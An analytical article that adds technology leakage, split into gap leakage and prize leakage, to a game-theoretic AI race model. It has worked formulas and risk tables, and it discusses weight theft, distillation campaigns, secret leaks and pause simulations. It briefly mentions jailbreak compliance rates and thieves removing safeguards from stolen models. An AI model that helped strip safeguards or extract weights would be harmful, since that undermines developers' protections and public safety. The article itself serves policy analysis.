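# Technology leakage in AI race models: effects on safety and on the incentive to race

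## The race model to which leakage is added

An AI race model is a game-theoretic model of several teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Technology leakage occurs when rivals gain part of the leading team's capability, which they may steal, copy or learn from a published paper. The question is whether leakage makes the race more or less dangerous.

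Informal arguments about the effects of leakage point in opposite directions. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expected open code and open science to make the race closer. If an AI's control system needs six more months of work after everything else runs, a team in a close race that stops to do that work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The same article also repeats an older point from economics, that developers who cannot keep the profits from an idea have less reason to pay for finding it. By that argument, leakage weakens the incentive to race. Comparing these effects requires a model that quantifies both the size of the lead and the value of winning.

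One race model to which leakage is added comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Recent work still starts from it, including *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

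### Scores, payoffs and enmity

Each of n teams has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Safety lowers the score because time and people used for precautions can't be used to go faster. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

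A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number from 0 to 1. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. If e = 0.4 and the winner chose s = 0.8, the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 and each loser's is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

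*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, points out that no team in this model would take safety precautions if they only slowed it down. Precautions are worth taking because the winning team also suffers if its AI causes a disaster, which is certain if the team took none (s = 0).

Each team draws its capability c independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and µ. A team that drops from total safety to none gains one point of score, so µ measures how much capability matters relative to taking risks. At µ = 2, the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by abandoning all precautions. At µ = 0.5, the range is half that gain, and a weak team can often overtake a strong one by taking risks.

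### What a Nash equilibrium is

To predict the teams' choices, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices (one per player) in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may randomise. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same moment.

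*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred to meet at the other.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, but when both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. An AI race can reach a similar equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues imagine one team reducing its safety a little and the others responding with cuts of their own, until no team gains from cutting further.

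Real teams might not play the equilibrium exactly. Holt and Roth note that people often fail to play the equilibrium when they first encounter a game, and that players in a game that happens only once have no past rounds to learn from. A race to the first transformative AI would be such a game, so the equilibrium is best read as the direction in which incentives push teams.

### How much safety the teams choose

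In every version of the model, a team faces the same trade-off when it considers cutting its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its score and may turn a loss into a win. Against a rival with the same safety level, turning a loss into a win is worth s − (1 − e)s = se, the payoff from winning minus the payoff from losing. But if the team was going to win anyway, it now wins with an AI that is riskier by ε. How the possible gain compares with the added risk depends on what the team knows about capabilities.

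Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is less odd than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues observed in 2013 that research groups knew their budgets and staff well enough but had little idea how hard AI was or which route led there. Every team is then in the same position, chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε raises that probability by ε/µ, which is the chance that the team would otherwise have missed first place by less than ε. The expected gain is seε/µ and the expected cost is ε/n. Setting them equal gives

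s = µ/(en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so when the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The same cap applies to the other two cases.

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but only the range from which the others' capabilities were drawn. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule s(x) that every team follows and under which a more capable team still gets a higher score. The most capable team then always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

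The effect of a cut takes slightly more care to work out here. Stronger teams also choose more safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. Write s′(x) for the rate at which safety rises with capability. An extra ε of score then overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) higher. (If safety is half of capability, a cut of 0.01 overtakes anyone up to 0.02 stronger.) The team's chance of winning therefore goes up by

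ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹].

Multiply this by se for the gain, set it against the cost ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, cancel the common factors, and what remains is se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)). A straight line through zero solves it:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1).

With two teams at full enmity, each team's safety is half its capability. Less capable teams take more risks because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and a less capable team rarely wins.

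Public information means that every team knows every capability. The calculation changes character, because nobody has to guess who is ahead. Let Δ be the capability gap between the leader and the second team, and let s be the leader's safety level. To win, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so the most it can get by overtaking is just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can afford precautions up to the point where the second team is indifferent between the two:

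s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader has capability 1.5, the second team has 1.1, and e = 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the leader chooses s = 0.5. To overtake, the second team would need a safety level just under 0.1, which would also be its payoff. Staying behind gives it 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the second team would have taken the lead, because overtaking would have given it almost 0.2, compared with 0.12 for staying behind.

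Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recover the leader's safety level of Δ/e as a limiting case of a more general model, and find that the second team chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.1 in the example. Both teams then score exactly 1.0, and the leader only just wins. The second team's willingness to cut corners therefore limits the leader's safety level, because the leader would lose if it added any more safety.

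### The risk of disaster

The risk in any one race is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw gives the overall probability of disaster:

- No information: 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.
- Private information: 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e. Otherwise the risk is that same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

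Two teams at full enmity with µ = 2 make a convenient example (n = 2, e = 1).

With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the risk is 0. This is a boundary case, since lowering µ to 1.9 raises the risk to 0.05.

With private information, the winner's capability is the higher of two draws between 0 and 2, which averages 4/3. The winner's safety is half its capability, so it averages 2/3, and the risk is 1/3.

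With public information, the leader is fully safe only if the gap is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other races, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ. A gap of size Δ has probability density 1 − Δ/2, so small gaps are the most common. The average risk across races is the integral of (1 − Δ)(1 − Δ/2) from 0 to 1, which is 5/12, or 0.417.

The same formulas give the risk for other settings:

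| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.219 |

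### What raises and lowers the risk

A larger µ never makes the race more dangerous. When skill dominates, skipping precautions does little to help a team win, and as µ approaches 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

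Lower enmity also reduces risk in all three information cases, because a team that cares less about losing gives up less safety to avoid it. At µ = 2, halving e lowers the private-information risk from 0.333 to 0.188 and the public-information risk from 0.417 to 0.229.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. Going from two teams to five at µ = 2 raises the no-information risk from 0 to 0.6. Private information at high µ is the exception. At µ = 10, the same change lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only low-capability teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the most capable one is less likely to be weak.

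Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public information is safer depends on the parameters. At full enmity, public information is never safer than private information, but with e = 0.5 and µ = 1 it is (a risk of 0.417 against 0.556). As µ grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ under private information but only in proportion to 1/µ under public information. This is because a race under private information is risky only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to have drawn a low capability, while under public information it is enough for the second team to be close behind.

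Emery-Xu and colleagues read two Cold War races this way. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. The United States, close behind, revived a low-priority satellite programme, failed with one launch in December and succeeded in January. The gap was small, and both sides could see it. In the missile race the United States did not know the gap. Its air force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the country built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Believing itself weak, it had taken the gamble that the model predicts when information is private. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these episodes to illustrate their model, so they are a weak test of it.

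### The assumptions that matter for leakage

Each team draws a fixed capability, so it can respond to incentives only by changing its level of safety. A team that loses interest in winning cannot slow down or spend less, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can, because they choose their speed. This limitation matters for the argument that leakage makes racing less worthwhile, because that argument implies changes in both safety and racing effort, and the model can show only the change in safety.

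The team with the highest score is also certain to win, however small its lead, so a close rival gives the leader a strong reason to cut precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the better team sometimes lose.

The model also assumes that only the winner's safety level affects the risk. Under public information at full enmity, the second team takes no precautions, but this adds no risk because its AI never runs. If a losing team's tests or unfinished systems could also do damage, the formulas above would understate the danger.

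Critics have questioned other simplifications. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. He particularly doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly, since customers may reward careful firms and some safety work improves products. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams do not fix their safety level permanently, since a laboratory may become much more careful late in the race if its leaders come to believe that their next system could be catastrophic. Roussel and colleagues change the payoffs so that a disaster can be worse than any defeat, and if it is bad enough, a pause by both sides becomes an equilibrium. These are fair objections to reading 0.417 as a forecast, but they matter less here, where the model is used to show whether risk rises or falls when one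 quantity changes and the others stay fixed.

Finally, the model has no leakage. Under public information, a team learns exactly how capable its rivals are but gains none of that capability, so the gap between teams, set by chance at the start, doesn't change during the race. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among their recommended ways to reduce enmity. But a leader that shared these would also give up some of its lead, so both the lead Δ and the enmity e would fall in s = Δ/e.

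## What a leakage parameter measures

Adding leakage to the race model takes two parameters, one for the capability gap and one for the value of winning.

### Gap leakage and prize leakage

Gap leakage (λ) is the share of the capability gap that leakage closes before the race has a winner. If the leader has capability c₁ and the laggard has c₂, the leak raises the laggard's capability to

c₂ + λ(c₁ − c₂),

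and the gap shrinks from Δ to (1 − λ)Δ. At λ = 0 nothing leaks, and at λ = 1 the laggard draws level. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, as in the earlier example, λ = 0.5 lifts the laggard to 1.3 and halves the gap to 0.2. The leader still has 1.5, because copying leaves the original in place.

When there are more than two teams, the effect of a leak depends on which team receives it. Suppose a third team has capability 0.7. A leak that closes half of its distance to the leader raises it to 1.1, level with the second team, and the gap that limits the leader's safety is still 0.4.

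Prize leakage (ρ) is the share of the winner's advantage that leakage removes after the race is won. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that advantage is the enmity e, the difference between a team's payoff when it wins safely and its payoff when a rival does. Leakage reduces it to (1 − ρ)e. In the simpler version, the winner still gets 1 and only the loser's payoff changes. If e = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, the advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the loser gets 0.4 instead of 0.2. A leak could also shrink the advantage by lowering the winner's payoff, for example if cheap copies force the winner to cut its prices. The winner would then also have less to lose from a disaster.

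Economists who study research races between firms make much the same distinction. *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers* calls the two kinds input spillovers and output spillovers. Input spillovers happen during the race, when researchers at different firms talk, publish or change jobs. Output spillovers happen in the market afterwards, when the winner cannot keep all the revenue from its invention. Input spillovers are broader than λ, because gap leakage runs only from the leader to the laggard. With input spillovers, a second firm's research can speed up the first firm's, or slow it down if both are hiring from the same small pool of researchers.

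### Why one number cannot stand for both

Leakage during the race and leakage after it should have separate parameters rather than a single "leakage rate", because either can occur without the other. A laggard may learn the leader's methods just before the finish and close the gap, and whoever then wins may still keep the whole prize. Alternatively, the laggards may never catch up during the race, but the winner's product may be easy to copy once it is on sale.

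In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The capability gap, Δ, affects each state's chance of winning. A separate parameter, W, measures the winner's advantage and allows for benefits that spill over to the loser. Each state has a threshold for the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the loss would exceed that threshold, the state prefers to pause, provided that its rival pauses too.

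With Δ = 0.1, W = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1), the leader's threshold is 0.39. Halving the gap (Δ) raises it to 0.96, so the leader needs a much stronger fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Halving the advantage (W) instead pushes the threshold below zero, and the leader pauses however bad or mild a catastrophe would be. The laggard's threshold falls in both cases, from 2.79 to 2.22 with half the gap and to 0.89 with half the advantage. A single leakage rate would not distinguish these two changes, even though they move the leader's threshold in opposite directions.

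*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly distinguishes leaks that shorten the leader's lead from leaks that shrink the prize, with leads measured in time. In one setting of that model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize by 2.5, which gives it a 71% chance against one otherwise equal rival. If a leak cuts the lead to six months, the chance drops to 61%. If a leak halves the prize without changing the arrival dates, the chance stays at 71%.

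Evidence from ordinary industry also suggests that the two can be measured separately. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors used data on American firms from 1980 to 2001 to measure separately how close firms were in technology and in product markets. Research by firms with similar technology helped a firm, while research by its market rivals took business away from it, and the first effect was larger.

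### A certain partial leak or a chance of complete theft

The formula for λ describes a leak of known size. Theft is often closer to all or nothing, because the thief either gets the file or does not. A model can represent this with a probability q that the whole gap closes.

Suppose Δ = 1 and e = 0.5. Without leakage, Δ/e is 2, and since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses total safety. If half the gap leaks for certain, Δ/e falls to 1 and the leader still chooses total safety. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of complete theft, and everyone learns the outcome before choosing safety. Half the time there is no theft and the leader's safety is 1, and half the time the gap and the leader's safety are both 0. Both leaks close half the gap on average, but the risk of disaster is 0 when the leak is certain and 0.5 when it is a gamble.

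The difference comes from the cap on safety. A leader that is far ahead has more lead than it needs to reach the cap, so a partial leak may use up only the surplus, whereas complete theft takes the whole lead. A smaller lead has no surplus. At Δ = 0.4 and e = 0.8, a certain loss of half the gap cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and a 50% chance of complete theft leaves safety at either 0 or 0.5, which also averages 0.25. In general, a chance of complete theft is worse than a certain leak of the same average size if Δ is greater than e, and equally bad otherwise.

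Both forms are plausible for AI. In the role-playing exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of a model or of algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in every game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that less ambitious operations could still erase a substantial part of the leader's advantage.

Nobody has a good estimate of q. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence for a low q, since a successful thief has reason to keep quiet and a victim may never find out. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced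 attackers.

### One copy or continuing access

A copy gets old. Suppose the gap is 0.4, the leader gains 0.4 of capability a year and the laggard gains 0.2 a year by its own efforts. The laggard steals everything today, so the gap is zero. If it then goes back to its own pace, it is 0.2 behind after one year and 0.4 behind after two. Without the theft it would have been 0.8 behind by then. A complete theft two years before the finish therefore amounts to λ = 0.5, and one year before the finish it amounts to about 0.67. (Stolen technology that also speeds up the laggard's later research would push these figures up.)

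A laggard with continuing access also gets the leader's later improvements, so λ does not fade. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company caught the Chinese developer MiniMax during such a campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

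A laggard can also lose its access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. If he is right, λ could fall sharply for a laggard that depends on distillation in the last months of a race, when leakage matters most.

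### At once or after a lag

Even perfect copying leaves a gap if it takes time. If the leader gains 0.05 of capability a month and the laggard receives everything six months late, the laggard is always 0.3 behind. If the gap would have been 0.4 without leakage, λ is only 0.25. With a one-month lag, λ rises to 0.875. With a lag of eight months or more, the leak is useless because the laggard does at least as well without it.

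Part of the lag comes from the leader's release schedule. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have internal capabilities that others can observe only later, as real AI companies do. Rivals can distil a model only once they can query it, normally after release. Stealing an unreleased model avoids this delay, which is why *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that internal models most need protection.

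### Before or after the teams choose their safety

So far the teams have known about the leak when they chose their precautions. In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and e = 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the second team chooses 0.1. Now half the gap leaks.

If both teams know about the leak beforehand, the gap is 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 0.75.

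If the leak arrives after both have fixed their safety levels, the leader still scores 1.0 but the laggard scores 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The laggard wins with almost no precautions, and the risk is 0.9. In this model, leakage can change who wins only when not everyone can respond to it.

Secret theft falls between these cases because only the thief knows about it. The leader keeps its safety level at 0.5. The laggard, now at 1.3, can win with any safety level below 0.3, so it picks one just under that, and the risk is about 0.7. This is slightly lower than when both teams knew, because the leader doesn't cut its safety and the laggard doesn't need to go further below 0.3. Secrecy was also common in the simulation games, where players often learned only near the end that their systems had been insecure and that their effort might have been for nothing.

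A leak that happens after the race is won cannot affect the gap, so it counts only towards ρ. A single theft may affect both the gap and ρ if the laggard uses what it stole to catch up and keeps using it after losing.

### The channels in 2026

**Stolen weights.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls weights the end-product of a developer's entire investment and warns that their theft could erase years of technological advantage. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, is more specific. The thief learns the model's architecture and can train away its safeguards. If the model is unreleased and good at AI research, the thief can also put it to work on that: Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes research five times faster. What stays behind is most of the knowledge of how to train such a model, along with the chips. (A model trained on its developer's internal documents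 might reveal some of the methods if asked.)

Weights are also bulky. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes. Almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even inside the company, so a data centre can restrict what data leaves and how fast. He thinks this makes weights the most realistic thing to protect.

**Distillation** is the best documented channel. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of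 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and that distillation greatly shortens these companies' development times and lowers their costs.

Distillation transfers the skills that the laggard asks about, which in these campaigns were mostly reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It doesn't transfer the weights or anything the leader has not released, and the laggard needs its own chips to train on what it collects. People disagree about how much of the gap it closes. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but it also campaigns for the export controls that this claim supports. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect. He notes that even if DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on outputs from OpenAI's o1, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. The number of exchanges is not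 enough to determine λ, which depends on what the laggard's model can do afterwards.

**Algorithmic secrets and staff moves.** A better training method may take only a sentence or two to describe. Brundage doubts that companies can protect many such secrets, since employees know them and often change jobs. A 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Secrets and staff give the laggard know-how that stolen weights don't provide, but the laggard still needs chips and has to pay for the training run because it doesn't get the finished model.

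**Publication.** A paper gives every rival the idea at once, including rivals that could never have stolen it, but usually not the code, data or practical experience. Less leaks this way now, because AI research has gone from very open to much more secretive within several years, according to the simulation-game paper.

**Open weights.** Some developers let anyone download their models. This transfers everything that a theft of weights would, but legally and to everyone, so it belongs with the leader's other decisions to share deliberately. Open releases often don't narrow the leader's lead, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But they can reduce the value of other leaks. Banerjee points out that if free models are only a couple of months behind the best, a stolen one adds little. The λ of a theft should therefore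 be measured relative to the models the laggard could have downloaded for free.

### Stolen weights without the chips to use them

Even if a laggard steals all of the leader's weights, λ can be less than 1, because λ is the share of the capability gap that leakage closes, and capability in this model includes money, talent and equipment. Suppose that the gap of 0.4 consists of 0.1 from the leader's current model, 0.1 from its training methods and 0.2 from its chips. Stealing the weights then closes at most 0.1 of the gap, so λ is at most 0.25. If the laggard has only enough chips to run half as many copies of the model as it could use, and the benefit falls in proportion, λ is at most 0.125.

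The Cipher Brief piece suggests that Chinese companies short of chips could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that take less compute to run, as DeepSeek has already done with its own R1. This would raise λ, though probably not to 1, since smaller models are generally less capable and the laggard would still lack the chips to train a successor on the leader's scale.

λ depends on the laggard's skill as well as its equipment. Leung and Kwok cite earlier work by Kamien and Zang, in which a firm must do its own research to be able to use what leaks from others. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. The same stolen file can therefore give a high λ for a strong laggard and a λ near zero for a weak one, so a modeller cannot estimate λ from the leak alone.

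The value of ρ in this case is more contested. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in data centres, says that a competitor with stolen weights can offer the model "at negligible marginal cost", which eliminates the original provider's advantage. That would make ρ equal to 1. Banerjee expects the original provider to keep nearly all of its advantage. He argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale, and that if the stolen model was unreleased, the owner would release it and undercut the thief.

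Banerjee has the better argument for a laggard without chips. Copying the file is easy, but serving millions of customers takes a great deal of hardware, which *CloakLM* assumes the competitor already has. If the prize is military or political, a government may need to run only a modest number of copies to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks or to monitor its own citizens. So ρ could be near 0 for the commercial prize and much higher for the strategic one.

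Theft can also cause harm that doesn't depend on who wins the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy their models safely. A laggard with few chips could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and cause serious damage without threatening the leader's position. Neither λ nor ρ measures that damage, because in the race model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

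## How a narrower capability gap lowers safety

In the race model, teams take more precautions when their capabilities lie far apart, so a leak that brings them closer lowers safety. This is the gap effect. Its size follows from formulas that Armstrong and colleagues had already derived. No published paper appears to put gap leakage (λ) into their model, so the extension below is new. (Bova and colleagues also extended the model, but by changing the payoffs.)

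### Leakage works like a smaller capability range

Suppose a leak reaches every laggard and closes the same share λ of each one's distance to the leader. With λ = 0.5, capabilities of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 become 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1, so the gaps between neighbours fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The same happens to the difference between any two teams i and j, because the leader's capability c₁ cancels:

[cᵢ + λ(c₁ − cᵢ)] − [cⱼ + λ(c₁ − cⱼ)] = (1 − λ)(cᵢ − cⱼ).

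The team with the highest score wins, so only differences matter. A leak therefore has the same effect on the race as drawing every capability from a range of (1 − λ)µ instead of µ. (The laggards do end up stronger in absolute terms, which a smaller µ would not produce, but absolute capability changes nothing in this model.) The safety levels become

- no information: s = (1 − λ)µ/(en)
- private information: s(x) = (1 − λ)x/(en − e + 1)
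- public information: s = (1 − λ)Δ/e

with a maximum of 1 in each case, as before.

With public information, the leak makes it easier for the second team to overtake. In the earlier race, the gap was 0.4, the enmity was 0.8 and the leader was at s = 0.5. If a quarter of the gap leaks, the gap falls to 0.3. A leader that stayed at 0.5 would now lose, because the second team would get almost 0.2 from overtaking and only 0.1 from staying behind. The leader therefore has to drop to s = 0.375, where both options give the second team 0.075.

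With no information, leakage narrows the gaps between teams' scores, and a safety cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/[(1 − λ)µ]. At λ = 0.5, this increase is twice what it would be without leakage. The expected loss from the cut is still ε/n, so every team cuts safety further.

The private-information case also assumes that a team knows the capability x it drew but not how much it gained from the leak. The gain is λ(c₁ − x), so a team that knew its gain could work out the leader's capability c₁ exactly.

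In the earlier example of two teams at full enmity with µ = 2, the risk of disaster rises when half of every capability gap leaks. With no information, it rises from 0 to 0.5. With private information, the winner's capability still averages 4/3, but its safety falls from half its capability to a quarter, so the risk rises from 0.333 to 0.667. With public information, the average gap falls from 2/3 to 1/3. No gap can now exceed 1, so the leader's safety always equals the gap, and the risk rises from 0.417 to 0.667.

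| Capability range (µ) | Gap leakage (λ) | (1 − λ)µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
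| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At λ = 1 the teams are equal, none of them takes any precautions, and disaster is certain.

### Which leads lose the most safety

Under public information, a leak that removes only a leader's surplus lead costs no safety. The leader keeps s = 1 as long as (1 − λ)Δ ≥ e, or

λ ≤ 1 − e/Δ.

With e = 0.8, a leader that is 1.6 ahead can lose half of its lead before it cuts any precautions, while one that is 1.0 ahead can lose only a fifth.

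A leader loses the most safety when its lead is just large enough for total safety. At full enmity and λ = 0.5, a leader that is 1 ahead loses 0.5 of safety. A leader that is 0.2 ahead loses only 0.1, because it had only 0.2 to begin with. At a lead of 1.5 the loss is 0.25, and at 2 it is zero.

With no information, the corresponding condition is λ ≤ 1 − en/µ. For two teams at full enmity with µ = 10, 80% of every gap could leak without either team cutting safety. With public or private information, any leak raises the average risk, because even when µ is large, some races are close and some winners are weak, and those races become less safe. At µ = 10, halving the gaps roughly doubles the risk with public information and roughly quadruples it with private information, although both risks start low.

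### The argument that a lead gives time for safety

People who worry about leakage seldom use these formulas. They argue that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety, and that leakage reduces safety by shortening the lead.

Bostrom describes two ways a leading team can use its extra time. It can pause to finish work on controlling the AI, for example if the control system needs six more months. It can also accept a safety method that makes the AI perform worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a team in a close race that chose the safe version could lose its lead. A team far ahead could run the slow version until it found a better method or arranged a global agreement to keep less safe systems from being launched. Openness threatens both options and also adds teams near the front, which makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

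*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates the value of a pause with a month-by-month model. A leading country and a laggard six months behind it both work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laggard advances through its own research and through leakage, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the gap were otherwise fixed, leakage alone would close about half of it in six months and nearly three-quarters in a year.

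If the leader stops to work on safety, the laggard keeps coming, but it has less to copy as it gets closer. With a gap of G, a leakage rate of δ and steady progress of a per month from its own research, it draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

For example, if its own research closes 4.1% of the original gap each month and δ = 0.106, it needs about 12 months to close the gap, compared with about 24 without leakage.

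In Gan's full simulation, in which research speeds up over time, the leader can also pause for 12 months before the laggard catches up. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if the leader takes that pause. Halving the leakage rate lets the leader pause for 15.2 months and lowers the risk to 18%. About 4 points of this 11-percentage-point drop come from the laggard's slower progress and about 7 from the longer pause.

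These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took how far behind the laggard is, how long it takes to catch up and the overall level of danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then inferred the leakage rate from these values. The simulation also assumes that the danger ends for both countries once either finishes.

For a lead to improve safety, the leader must also use it at the right time. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. With no rival, the rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a laggard racing behind, it raises the risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when its systems are most dangerous, and the laggard catches up, building equally powerful systems with fewer precautions.

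Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, shares this premise. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would press firms in both countries to release models faster and skip prudent safety measures. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and China gets comparable systems only in 2029 or 2030, which leaves democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

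Anthropic supports its concern with figures on Chinese safety practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures fit the race model's prediction that a laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader. They don't show that a close rival makes the leader reduce its precautions, which the argument depends on.

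### The argument that leakage shortens the lead

Bostrom expects openness to equalise algorithms and leave computing power and data as the main differences between teams. He explains in a footnote why shared ideas help small teams so much. Suppose building an AI takes several key ideas and a team working in secret has to find all of them itself. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, a group of ten such researchers has a 65% chance.

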